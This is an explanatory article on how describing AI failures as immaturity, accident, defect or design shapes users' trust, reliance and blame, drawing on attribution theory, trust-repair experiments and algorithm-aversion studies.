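# How describing AI failures as immaturity, accident, defect or design affects users' trust

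## Four ways to describe a failure, and how trust is measured

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a wrong or harmful answer, the company behind it usually gives some explanation. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study how these explanations change what users believe about the system and how they use it afterwards. Their work draws on older research on trust in autopilots and other automation, and on experiments on how people take advice.

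Most descriptions of AI failures fit one of four framings. *Immaturity framing* describes a failure as part of an early stage that the system will outgrow. *Accident framing* describes it as an unintended slip or a chance event. *Defect framing* attributes it to a fault in the product that lasts until the maker repairs it. *Design framing* attributes it to a choice the maker made, such as an objective, an incentive or a trade-off.

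### One wrong dose

In an invented case, a man with poor kidney function asks a chatbot how much of a prescription painkiller he can take. The chatbot gives the ordinary adult dose, about three times what his kidneys can safely clear, and he ends up in hospital. The maker could publish any of the following statements.

| Framing | Statement | Cause | Who could have prevented it | What happens next |
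|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | "Our assistant is still learning about medicines." | Too little training so far | Nobody yet, except a user who double-checked | Errors fall as the system develops |
| Accident | "This was a rare slip." | Chance | Nobody in particular | The same question nearly always gets a right answer |
| Defect | "A bug dropped the kidney results from the conversation." | A specific fault | The maker, by testing | The error recurs until the repair, then stops |
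| Design | "We built it to answer at once, without asking about kidney function." | A decision | The maker, by deciding otherwise | The error survives new versions until the decision changes |

The man in hospital has only one answer and can't check these claims, but someone with access to the chatbot could. If they asked it his question two hundred times, calling the error "rare" would be fair if three answers were wrong and false if most were. If the cause is a bug of the kind in the table, the error should disappear once the maker fixes it. Checking the immaturity claim requires error rates from successive versions, and checking the design claim requires a trial in which the chatbot asks about kidneys first.

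These descriptions overlap in real systems. *User Beware*, a case series on drug dosing for patients with kidney impairment, explains that a language model produces text by sampling from probabilities, so identical questions can yield different doses. That sounds like an accident, but the article also points out that training puts fluency and apparent helpfulness ahead of numerical correctness. Makers choose how to train their models. Calling such a dose an accident would accurately describe the single answer, but it would not explain why a product that samples its doses was answering the question at all.

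Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, measured how often a related failure occurs. They wrote 120 questions in which a caregiver asks what to do about a diabetic child's high blood sugar, and counted the replies that recommended insulin at once without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose. The share ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface, which received 50 of the questions. A rate of 98% is too high to call a slip. Yet such replies became very rare when the question mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose, a version given to four of the models, so those models would have looked safe to a caregiver who included that detail.

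Older ways of sorting failures fit three of the four framings. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, describes one scheme for human error (slips, lapses, mistakes and violations) and another for robots (system, design, expectation and user failures). An accident is close to a slip, and a defect is close to a system failure. The robot scheme's "design failure" is narrower than the design framing because it covers designers' misunderstandings but not trade-offs they understood. Neither scheme has a category for immaturity, which describes when in the system's life a failure happened but not its cause.

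How a failure is described also affects who has to act. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) pairs system and design errors with repair and redesign, which are the maker's responsibility, and pairs user and expectation errors with explanation and training, which require the user to change. The word "defect" also has legal consequences, because the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 7 lists a product's ability to keep learning after sale among the factors in judging whether it is defective, so a product can be both "still learning" and "defective" under European law.

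Users give similar explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 14% of responses to a hallucination (an invented fact) expressed a belief that AI can improve over time. After a biased reply, about 12% attributed the error to how someone had programmed the system and 9% to its training data. After a factual error, 12% attributed it to the user.

### Trust, reliance and blame

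Trust here means a user's belief that a system will perform well or act in good faith. Reliance means following, using or delegating to the system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, with trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other factors can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

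People also sometimes rely more on the source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who took part in interviews and think-aloud sessions trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable, but social barriers made it harder to ask them.

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. The most widely used, the Trust in Automation Scale, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. They cover both performance ("The system is reliable") and intent ("The system is deceptive"). A single average mixes the two, so describing a failure as design could leave the score roughly unchanged if it makes the product look competent but its maker cynical. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on modern AI applications and produced a three-statement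 version. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, also list behavioural and physiological measures.

People can score high on trust or use a system heavily even when their trust is not well founded. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants did not know where each answer came from. They found low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers and were about as willing to act on them. Ideally, users would show *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Calibrated trust is the belief that corresponds to this behavior.

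*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can rely on an AI system more without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group agreed with the system more, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% in the first group, but overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. They still made more correct decisions overall (66.9%, compared with 61.8%) because most of the advice was good. If both groups had behaved the same way with a system that was right only 40% of the time, the second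 group would have been less accurate than the first (52.2%, compared with 53.4%).

Framings probably affect trust in the same indiscriminate way. "Still learning" and "a rare slip" describe a system in general, so they don't help a user tell which of its next ten answers will be wrong. Such a phrase can at most raise or lower trust in all the answers, which helps a user whose general level of trust was badly off and harms one whose level was about right. Fuller explanations carry a similar risk. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students used an automated aid to search slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. Learning why the aid might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

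Blame is the responsibility for a bad outcome that people assign to the system, its developer or its user, and it can change independently of all these measures. If the man in hospital accepts that his dose was a rare slip, he may forgive the maker and still never ask a chatbot about medicine again. He may be furious to learn that the maker left out a question about his kidneys for the sake of speed, yet keep using the product for recipes because he now has a fair idea of which questions not to ask it.

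### Weight of advice

Where the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree. A participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a revised one. Psychologists call this set-up the judge-advisor system, and the measure that comes out of it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

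Say someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, sees advice of 140 and revises the guess to 130. The weight given to the advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 30 / 40 = 0.75, so the person has moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the guess didn't change, and 1 means the person fully adopted the advice.

The measure can detect the effect of a change in wording. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to count the crowd in a photograph and gave everyone the same advice, which was the true number. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11. In a later experiment, half the advice was double the true number. This bad advice lowered the weight more when it was attributed to the algorithm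 (by more than 0.14) than when it was attributed to the crowd (by about 0.11).

The formula has no value when the first guess equals the advice, so researchers drop those cases. Bogert and colleagues take absolute values of the numerator and denominator, so a person who moves away from the advice looks like one who moved towards it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, keep the signs, so weights can fall below 0 or exceed 1. In their example, a participant goes from 600 to 4,480 after seeing advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. They exclude such outliers from the analysis.

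A larger limitation is that the formula leaves out the true answer. A weight of 0.75 cuts the person's error from 40 to 10 if the jar holds 140 sweets, but raises it from 5 to 25 if the jar holds 105. A framing that raises the weight of advice therefore increases reliance, but whether that helps the user depends on the advice.

### What each kind of study can show

The simplest design is the written scenario, in which people read a short story about a system and then answer questions. McGrath and colleagues had 90 people read about a virtual assistant that had once picked them a phone plan. Half read that the plan had turned out badly, and their trust averaged 3.38 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the rest. The method suits research on framing because two groups can read stories that differ by a single sentence. However, participants only report how they intend to treat an imaginary product,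 and they have nothing to lose.

Advice tasks that pay for accuracy give participants a small financial stake in their answers. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 for taking part and up to $0.26 more for correct answers to logic puzzles and counting problems. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count separately how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice, so this design is the best suited to measuring appropriate reliance.

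In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

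Bidding less for a worse tool is sensible. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for the unreasonable case, where people avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. People with this aversion penalize a simple algorithmic tool for a small mistake more harshly than they would a human adviser.

In a simulated-chatbot study, participants talk to what looks like a working system, but researchers have prepared its replies. The researchers can therefore show every participant the same failure at the same point and vary how it is described, which is hard to do with a live product. However, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that simulated systems may not reproduce how real ones, or their users, behave. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance they reviewed, seven had simulated the AI.

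Surveys and interviews reach people who already use real products. A survey can show how common an opinion is, but it is weak evidence of what causes what. If people who call a chatbot "experimental" also forgive its errors, the word may have made them lenient, or they may have chosen it because they were already lenient. Interviews reveal people's reasons, such as the students' reluctance to approach an expert, but they include too few people to show how common those reasons are.

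For immaturity framing, the most important gap in the research is the shortage of long-term studies. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the experiments they reviewed measured reliance in one-off interactions, and that 20 of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers. Describing an AI as "still learning" implies that it will improve over the coming months, and a participant who leaves after twenty minutes can't check whether it does.

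## What psychological theory predicts about each description

Attribution theory is about how people explain events and how those explanations affect what they feel and do next. Its most influential version grew out of research on success and failure at school. Weiner (1985) argued in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* that people can find endless reasons for a failure, but that three properties of the reason they settle on explain much of their reaction.

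*Locus* is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who failed, *stability* is whether the cause lasts, and *controllability* is whether someone could have chosen otherwise. If a pupil fails maths for lack of aptitude, the cause is internal, stable and uncontrollable. Laziness is also internal and stable, but most people think a lazy pupil could have worked harder. Bad luck is external, soon passes and is beyond anyone's control.

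### Expectations and anger

In Weiner's account, people's expectations depend on how stable they think a cause is. They become surer that a failure will happen again if they attribute it to a stable cause, but not if they attribute it to an unstable one, when they may expect something different. Earlier psychologists had credited locus, meaning whether the cause is internal or external to the person, because people who win at a game of skill usually expect to win again, while people who win at a game of chance often expect to lose next time. Weiner pointed out that skill also lasts longer than luck, and that stability could explain the exceptions. Gamblers who believe in winning streaks, for example, expect another win because they treat luck as something that lasts.

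The rule seems to hold for products. Weiner describes a 1984 study by the consumer researcher Valerie Folkes in which customers who blamed a bad company expected more trouble and wanted a refund, while those who blamed a bad shipment expected the next item to be fine and preferred an exchange. Weiner conceded that none of the studies he had collected was definitive, although they agreed closely with one another. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, he called the links from causes to expectations and emotions "definitively replicable".

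Anger depends mainly on whether someone could have controlled the cause. Weiner cites a survey in which James Averill asked people to describe something that had made them angry. Of the episodes they described, 59% involved a deliberate and unjustified act, and another 28% involved an avoidable accident. When nobody could have prevented the harm, people tend to feel pity instead. Most people seem to know this, since someone who misses a dinner is more likely to blame a flat tyre than a television programme. Anger is also stronger when a controllable cause is lasting, as with a colleague who never makes an effort. Weiner warned that a cause doesn't always produce the expected emotion.

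The four framings fit on these dimensions roughly as follows.

| Framing | Where the cause lies | Does it last? | Could the maker have controlled it? | Predicted expectations | Predicted anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | The system's stage of development | It fades | Not yet | Better performance later | Low |
| Accident | Chance | No | No | Little change | Low |
| Defect | A fault in the product | Until the repair | Partly, by testing | Worse until the repair, then better | Moderate |
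| Design | The maker's decision | Until the maker decides otherwise | Yes | The same failures in later versions | High |

Users may classify these causes differently. Weiner held that the dimensions stay constant but that people differ over where a given cause belongs on them. He had once classed ability as stable, but later accepted that people may see it as unstable "if learning is possible". A company that describes its chatbot as "still learning" relies on this possibility to present a lack of ability, normally a discouraging explanation, as temporary.

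Immaturity and accident both count as unstable causes, but they imply different things about the next answer. An accident leaves the system's error rate unchanged, and possibly low, whereas an immature system makes more errors now than it will later. Users who take "still learning" to mean only that the problem is temporary may trust the next answer before the system has improved.

The predictions of low anger may also fail. Averill found that avoidable accidents made people angry, so calling a failure "a rare slip" should calm only those who believe the maker couldn't have prevented it. The man who took the wrong painkiller dose might accept that the chatbot was still learning about medicines and still be furious that the company let it answer questions about them. Researchers have since directly tested how controllability affects reactions to AI systems.

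Some theorists also classify causes by how many situations they affect. Weiner left this property out because no study of how ordinary people sort causes had found it. It may matter more for software than for exams. A bug that drops kidney results affects answers to one kind of question, whereas describing the AI as "still learning about medicines" casts doubt on every answer about drugs.

### Lack of ability and lack of honesty

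Researchers who study broken trust distinguish a *competence violation*, which people attribute to a lack of ability, from an *integrity violation*, which they attribute to a lack of honesty or good will. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested how much this distinction matters when the act stays the same. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview. The recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. In half the films the rumour was that she hadn't known the tax rules, and in the other half that she had done it on purpose. She then either admitted it, apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

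The students' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Accusation | Response | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Apologising worked better than denial for ignorance, but worse for dishonesty. The comparison between the two apologies is the most relevant to AI failures, because the applicant admits to the same faulty return in both. Her integrity rating was 5.32 when she had been ignorant and 2.73 when she had acted deliberately. Her competence rating was higher when she had acted deliberately, at 5.74 compared with 4.56.

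Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret a single act. Even a skilled accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so one doesn't prove incompetence, and later good work can outweigh it. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so one false return convinces them that she is dishonest. Later honest returns help little because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

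In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When she was guilty of deliberate misreporting, students who had heard her deny it rated her integrity about as low as those who had heard her apologise (2.72 and 2.63). Kim and colleagues conclude that people hardly punish such lies, although willingness to hire her did fall, from 4.07 to 2.82. When she was guilty only of ignorance, a false denial cut her integrity rating from 4.60 to 2.62, about as low as for deliberate misreporting. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in two countries that supported the prediction that silence is also a poor response to both kinds of violation.

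Describing a failure as immaturity, an accident or a defect presents it as a matter of competence. Describing it as a design choice can raise doubts about the maker's integrity. Plenty of users would accept a chatbot that gives up some accuracy for speed if its maker said so openly. They are more likely to question the maker's honesty if it hid the choice or made it to benefit itself at their expense. Such a maker has an incentive to blame immaturity instead, and the experiments suggest that this would preserve users' trust until someone discovered that the failure was a choice.

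The two theories make different predictions about what happens after a repair. If the chatbot's maker changes its decision and has the chatbot ask about kidney function before giving a dose, Weiner's rule predicts that users' expectations will recover, because the cause is gone. Kim and colleagues' account predicts that users will stay suspicious if they took the original decision as a sign of bad faith, because a company that skipped one safeguard may be skipping others.

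Applying these results to AI takes some caution. The participants were students judging a stranger in an imaginary hiring decision, and the stranger was a person with her own motives. Chatbot users may judge the system's competence separately from the company's integrity.

### Responsibility in a public crisis

Companies usually explain themselves to the public at large. Fuoli et al. note that crisis-communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, which conflicts with the finding that denial can work better after an integrity violation. Situational crisis communication theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Coombs built on Weiner's work, offers a more conditional answer. In his theory, the right response depends on how much responsibility the public assigns to the organisation, and he sorts crises into three groups on that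 basis:

- *Victim* crises, such as natural disasters, false rumours and product tampering, for which people hardly blame the organisation.
- *Accidental* crises, such as harm from a technical fault, for which they blame it a little.
- *Intentional* crises, for which they blame it heavily. These include misdeeds but also accidents and product harm caused by human error.

Accident framing belongs in the accidental group and design framing in the intentional one. A defect could go in either. A bug that nobody could have foreseen is a technical fault, but if reporters learn that an employee skipped a test, the public will probably treat the failure as human error. Pleading immaturity is what Coombs would call an excuse, a claim that the company had limited control over what happened, rather than a type of crisis.

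An accident can do as much damage as an intentional crisis if the organisation has had similar crises before or has a reputation for treating people badly. Calling a failure "a rare slip" should therefore become less effective with each repetition. "Still learning" may stay effective for longer because it prepares people for further failures, but each of those failures adds to the company's record of failures.

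Coombs recommends that organisations accept more responsibility as the public blames them more, moving from denial through excuses to apology and compensation. In his experiments, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse combined with information and concern for the victims. An overly generous response can make people suspect the crisis is worse than they had thought. But excuses need solid evidence, because when a company and the press describe a failure differently, people believe whichever they find more credible.

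Coombs measures success by reputation, which a company could protect without making users' reliance any more appropriate. But Coombs also holds that an organisation must tell people how to protect themselves before it attends to its image. In the painkiller case, the company would have to warn other people with kidney disease not to rely on the chatbot's doses, even before anyone knew the cause of the failure.

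### Lowered expectations: assimilation and contrast

Makers often call a product "experimental" before anything has gone wrong, which lowers users' expectations. Consumer researchers have two opposed theories of how expectations then affect people's ratings of a product. According to *assimilation* theories, ratings move towards what people expected, perhaps because people are reducing the discomfort of having been wrong or noticing mainly what confirms their expectations. According to *contrast* theory, people exaggerate the gap between what they expected and what they got, so their ratings move away from the expectation.

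A simple formula shows why the difference matters:

rating = performance + k × (expectation − performance)

Here k is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer that deserves 2 out of 7. Users who saw no label expected a 6, and users who read "experimental" expected a 3. If k is 0.2, users without the label rate the answer 2.8 and those with it 2.2, so the label makes a bad answer look worse. If k is −0.2, the ratings are 1.2 and 1.8, so the label makes it look better. A company that underpromises in the hope of being forgiven is assuming that contrast will occur.

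Most of the evidence from consumer research favours assimilation, but the effect is small. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019) combined 82 samples with 19,102 people and found that higher expectations went with higher satisfaction, with a correlation of .29 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was .40 in surveys that measured everything after use, when people may misremember what they had expected. In 26 experiments it was .18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. How well people thought the product had performed was much more strongly correlated with satisfaction, at .65. Schiebler's own experiment found no effect of expectations.

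Contrast may still occur when the gap between expectations and performance is very large. Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, found that people could rate a product less favourably when their expectations were far above its performance than when the gap was somewhat smaller. A modest warning and a drastic one could therefore have opposite effects.

Schiebler also found a stronger link for services (.33) than for products (.23), and suggests this is because service quality is harder to judge. By the same reasoning, an "experimental" label should affect ratings of medical answers, which most users can't evaluate, more than ratings of code, which users can test by running it. Researchers have since tested whether assimilation or contrast occurs with AI by describing the same system with different metaphors.

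### When checking pays

These theories are about how people react, and a small calculation can show whether the reaction makes sense. Suppose a wrong answer costs a user $50, checking an answer costs $3 and always reveals an error, and the system is wrong 10% of the time. Then:

expected loss from not checking = error rate × cost of a wrong answer = 0.10 × $50 = $5

The expected loss of $5 is more than the $3 cost of checking, so the user should check. The break-even point is an error rate of 6%, because 0.06 × $50 = $3. If a later release errs 4% of the time, the expected loss is $2 and checking is no longer worth $3. Real checks also miss some errors. A check that caught only half of them would save $2.50 per answer at the current 10% rate, so it wouldn't be worth $3 either.

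Now suppose the maker truthfully describes the system as immature. The error rate is still 10% today, so the user should keep checking today's answers. Someone who stops checking immediately because the problem is temporary loses an average of $2 per answer until the system improves. The description should instead affect when the user tests the system again. Retesting would be of little use if the system never improved, but if its error rate falls to 4%, a user who keeps checking wastes $1 per answer.

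Users who check every answer gather evidence of whether a system has improved, but they need a lot of it. In 100 answers, a system with a 10% error rate makes ten errors on average, and one that has improved to 4% makes four. The unimproved system still has about a 12% chance of making six errors or fewer, so a week of good answers is weak evidence of improvement. People who gave up after the first failure learn nothing about later versions unless someone else publishes the error rates.

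If a failure really was an accident, the user should go on as before, provided the error rate they had assumed was right. A user who learns that a failure follows from a design choice should keep checking the affected answers through new releases until the maker changes its decision or tests show that the errors have fallen.

All this assumes that users know the error rate, and many don't. Someone who guesses 2% may not be checking at all. If the word "experimental" leads them to raise their guess to 10%, they should start checking immediately. The word can therefore justify being more careful today, though it gives people no reason to be less careful.

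A system that improves during use is another exception, because it may already be better than its record. If it made 15 errors in its first hundred answers and 5 in its second hundred, its overall error rate is 10%, but its current rate may be nearer 5%. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.50, and the user can stop checking. To know this, the user needs to see the recent figures as well as be told that the system is "learning".

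A defect may also affect only known inputs. Suppose the 10% error rate comes entirely from a bug that makes the AI answer wrongly whenever a question mentions kidney results, as ten in every hundred do. Checking all hundred answers would cost $300 and checking none would cost $500 in errors, but a user who knew about the bug could check just those ten for $30.

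## Experiments on algorithms described or shown as learning

Weiner's theory predicts that people will expect more failures from an adviser if they think the cause of its mistakes is lasting. People seem quicker to assume a lasting cause when the adviser is an algorithm than when it is another person. In forecasting experiments, many participants gave up on an algorithm after seeing it err, and most doubted that it could learn from its mistakes. If that doubt drives them away, a company could win users back by showing that its system improves. Researchers have tested this approach, as well as the much cheaper one of just describing the system as "learning".

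### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers. They read real application data, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's eventual rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the right answers, another made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in ten paid rounds, which earned them a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

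The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger in the admissions task and 90–97% larger when ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model beat the human. Even this group bet on the model less often than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it. Seeing a human forecaster's larger errors did not make people less willing to bet on the human.

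Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it perform expected about 15. It actually placed 6 correctly. The effect on betting was harder to defend. Among participants who thought the model came closer to perfection than they did, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

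Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model's skills with the human forecaster's, from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but the human better at learning from mistakes (averages of 3.67 to 3.91 in the four studies that asked) and improving with practice (3.63 to 3.85). In Weiner's terms, they treated the model's errors as stable and the human's as unstable.

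Participants were right that the model wouldn't learn, since it was a formula fitted to old data and nothing in the procedure updated it. But they overestimated how much they would improve themselves. In the second study, they saw the right answer after each of 15 practice forecasts, yet their average error only fell from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 in the ten paid forecasts that followed. The model's average error was 22.6 both times. Fifteen forecasts is not much practice, but participants were choosing a forecaster for only the next ten rounds, so an ability to learn over several years wouldn't have helped them.

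These ratings were exploratory and can't show that doubts about learning caused anyone to abandon the model. Findings also differ on how widespread algorithm aversion is. Chacón, Herrera and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Algorithm Advice Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found it in 75% of 122 tasks. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign of it when people evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that persuading people that models can learn might reduce the aversion, but left this for future research to test.

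### Watching an algorithm improve

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this by showing people an algorithm that improved. They asked participants to imagine managing a call centre with a new client and to forecast the number of calls on particular days. The average was 5,000 calls a day. For each day, participants saw six facts that affected the number of calls, including the day of the week, recent sales and whether a promotion was running.

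Participants made eight unpaid practice forecasts and learned the true number after each. The ninth forecast determined a bonus of up to twice the basic payment. For that forecast, each participant had either an "Industry Expert" with long experience or "Prediction Software" with a long product history as an adviser. The researchers measured the weight of advice in that round.

Two groups saw their adviser's estimates only in the ninth round. The other four also saw them during practice. In two of those four, the adviser improved, with errors of 12.0%, 7.8%, 6.2%, 5.5%, 5.1%, 4.8%, 4.6% and 4.5%. In the other two, the adviser's errors went up and down between 4.5% and 6.3% with no clear trend. Both advisers finished on 4.5%, and the improving one had the higher average error (6.3% against 5.5%). If people relied more on the improving adviser, a better last impression or overall record couldn't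 explain it. The human and the software gave identical estimates.

The average weights of advice in the ninth round were:

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen before, no improvement | Seen before, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People who had watched the software make errors without improving gave it much less weight than people who had never seen it at work. Those who had watched it improve gave it 23.7 percentage points more weight than those who had watched it stay about the same. Familiarity with the human expert did not reduce the weight people gave the expert, even though the expert made the same errors as the software.

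Participants in this experiment never read that the software was "learning", and its "long product history" even suggested maturity. They had to notice the improvement themselves, and a separate trial with 267 people confirmed that people generally did. The effect therefore came from evidence of falling errors, not from a description of the software as immature.

The figures are imprecise. Berger and colleagues excluded 184 people for failing an attention check, entering implausible numbers or answering unusually fast or slowly, which left 452 people in groups of 68 to 89. They also kept weights below 0 and above 1, which made the results more variable. Judging by the standard errors they report for similar comparisons, the true gap between the improving and the unimproved software could plausibly be anything from a point or two to more than 40 points. If the gap is about 24 points, a repeat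 of the same size would have little better than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Participants gave the most weight, 74.6%, to software they had never seen at work. That was 11 percentage points more than they gave to software they had watched improve. The gap could easily be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that a company gains more reliance by showing its system's progress than by showing no record at all. Showing progress recovered about two thirds of the weight the software lost when people saw it err.

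### Whether the improving software deserved more weight

Relying more on advice is an improvement only if the advice is accurate enough to justify it. How much weight an adviser deserves in the ninth round depends on how accurate its advice is likely to be in that round, given its record. Two advisers with the same error in the latest round may therefore deserve different weights, and the one with the worse average does not necessarily deserve less.

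Suppose a participant's own errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. The most accurate mixture of the two estimates then gives the advice this weight:

best weight = own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

In an earlier trial of the task, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average. An equally accurate adviser should get half the weight. If the adviser's expected error is 4.5%, the best weight is 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) = 30.25 / 50.5, or about 60%. The table shows the weights this formula gives under three ways of predicting the adviser's ninth error.

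| Prediction for round nine | Best weight, no improvement | Best weight, improved |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all eight rounds | 50% | 43% |
| The same error as in round eight | 60% | 60% |
| The average if there is no trend, the latest error if there is one | 50% | 60% |
| *Weight participants gave the software* | *39.9%* | *63.6%* |

The third prediction is the most sensible. The unimproved software's error of 4.5% in round eight was its lowest, so its next error would probably be closer to its average of 5.5%. The improving software had a worse average but had become the better adviser. Its errors had levelled off at 4.8%, 4.6% and 4.5% in the last three rounds, and its 12.0% error in round one was of little use for predicting round nine.

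The improving software deserved about 10 points more weight than the software that stayed the same, but participants gave it almost 24 points more. Most of the excess arose because people who watched the software stay the same gave it about 10 points too little weight, while people who watched it improve gave it close to the best weight. On this reading, demonstrated improvement mainly stopped people from giving the software too little weight. People gave a human expert with the same unimproved record a weight of 64.2%, about 14 points too much.

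The consequences for accuracy were small. With the same formula's assumptions, the error of the mixture is:

mixed error = √(weight² × adviser's error² + (1 − weight)² × own error²)

Someone who gave the improving software 63.6% of the weight would have an expected error of about 3.5%, compared with about 3.8% for someone who gave it 39.9%. The difference is about 14 calls on an average day. A large change in reliance can therefore have little effect on accuracy, at least when the adviser is about as good as the people it advises. The calculation assumes that everyone in a group gave the average weight. A group split between people who ignore the advice and people who copy it would do worse.

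Another possible explanation for the extra weight is that the improving software was more accurate in the later rounds. Berger and colleagues matched the two advisers only in round eight. Over the last four rounds, the improving software's average error was 4.75%, while the other's was above 5%. Participants who remembered only the last few rounds would have had a better impression of the improving software without forming any view about whether it could learn. Showing a third group the improving software's eight errors in a jumbled order, still ending on 4.5%, would have kept the average the same but removed the trend.

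Unlike real users, participants also couldn't quit after a bad first forecast. The improving software was off by 12.0% in the first round, more than twice the participants' own usual error, and they had to watch seven more forecasts. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how badly a system can start before people permanently lose confidence in it, and that real machine learning sometimes gets worse before it gets better.

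### Telling people that an algorithm can learn

Few users will complete eight rounds of practice, and a company is more likely to tell them that its system learns. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report seven preregistered studies covering several kinds of prediction. They found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes, and that highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn can reduce this aversion.

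Reich and colleagues base this explanation on mediation analysis, which tests whether a measured belief statistically accounts for a choice, and on moderation analysis, which tests whether an effect grows or shrinks under different conditions. Mediation analysis alone can't rule out that people who already liked an algorithm credited it with more ability to learn.

A company that wants to highlight learning may report that its algorithm was right 65% of the time last year and is right 85% of the time now. People might then choose the algorithm because it improved, or only because it is now 85% accurate, which is what matters to someone choosing an adviser today. To isolate the effect of the improvement, researchers would need another group to read that the algorithm had been 85% accurate all year. If just as many people in that group chose it, the improvement would have added nothing. Berger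 and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating this effect. Both versions of the software ended with the same error and the improving one had the worse average, yet the people who saw it improve gave it more weight than the other group gave the version that didn't.

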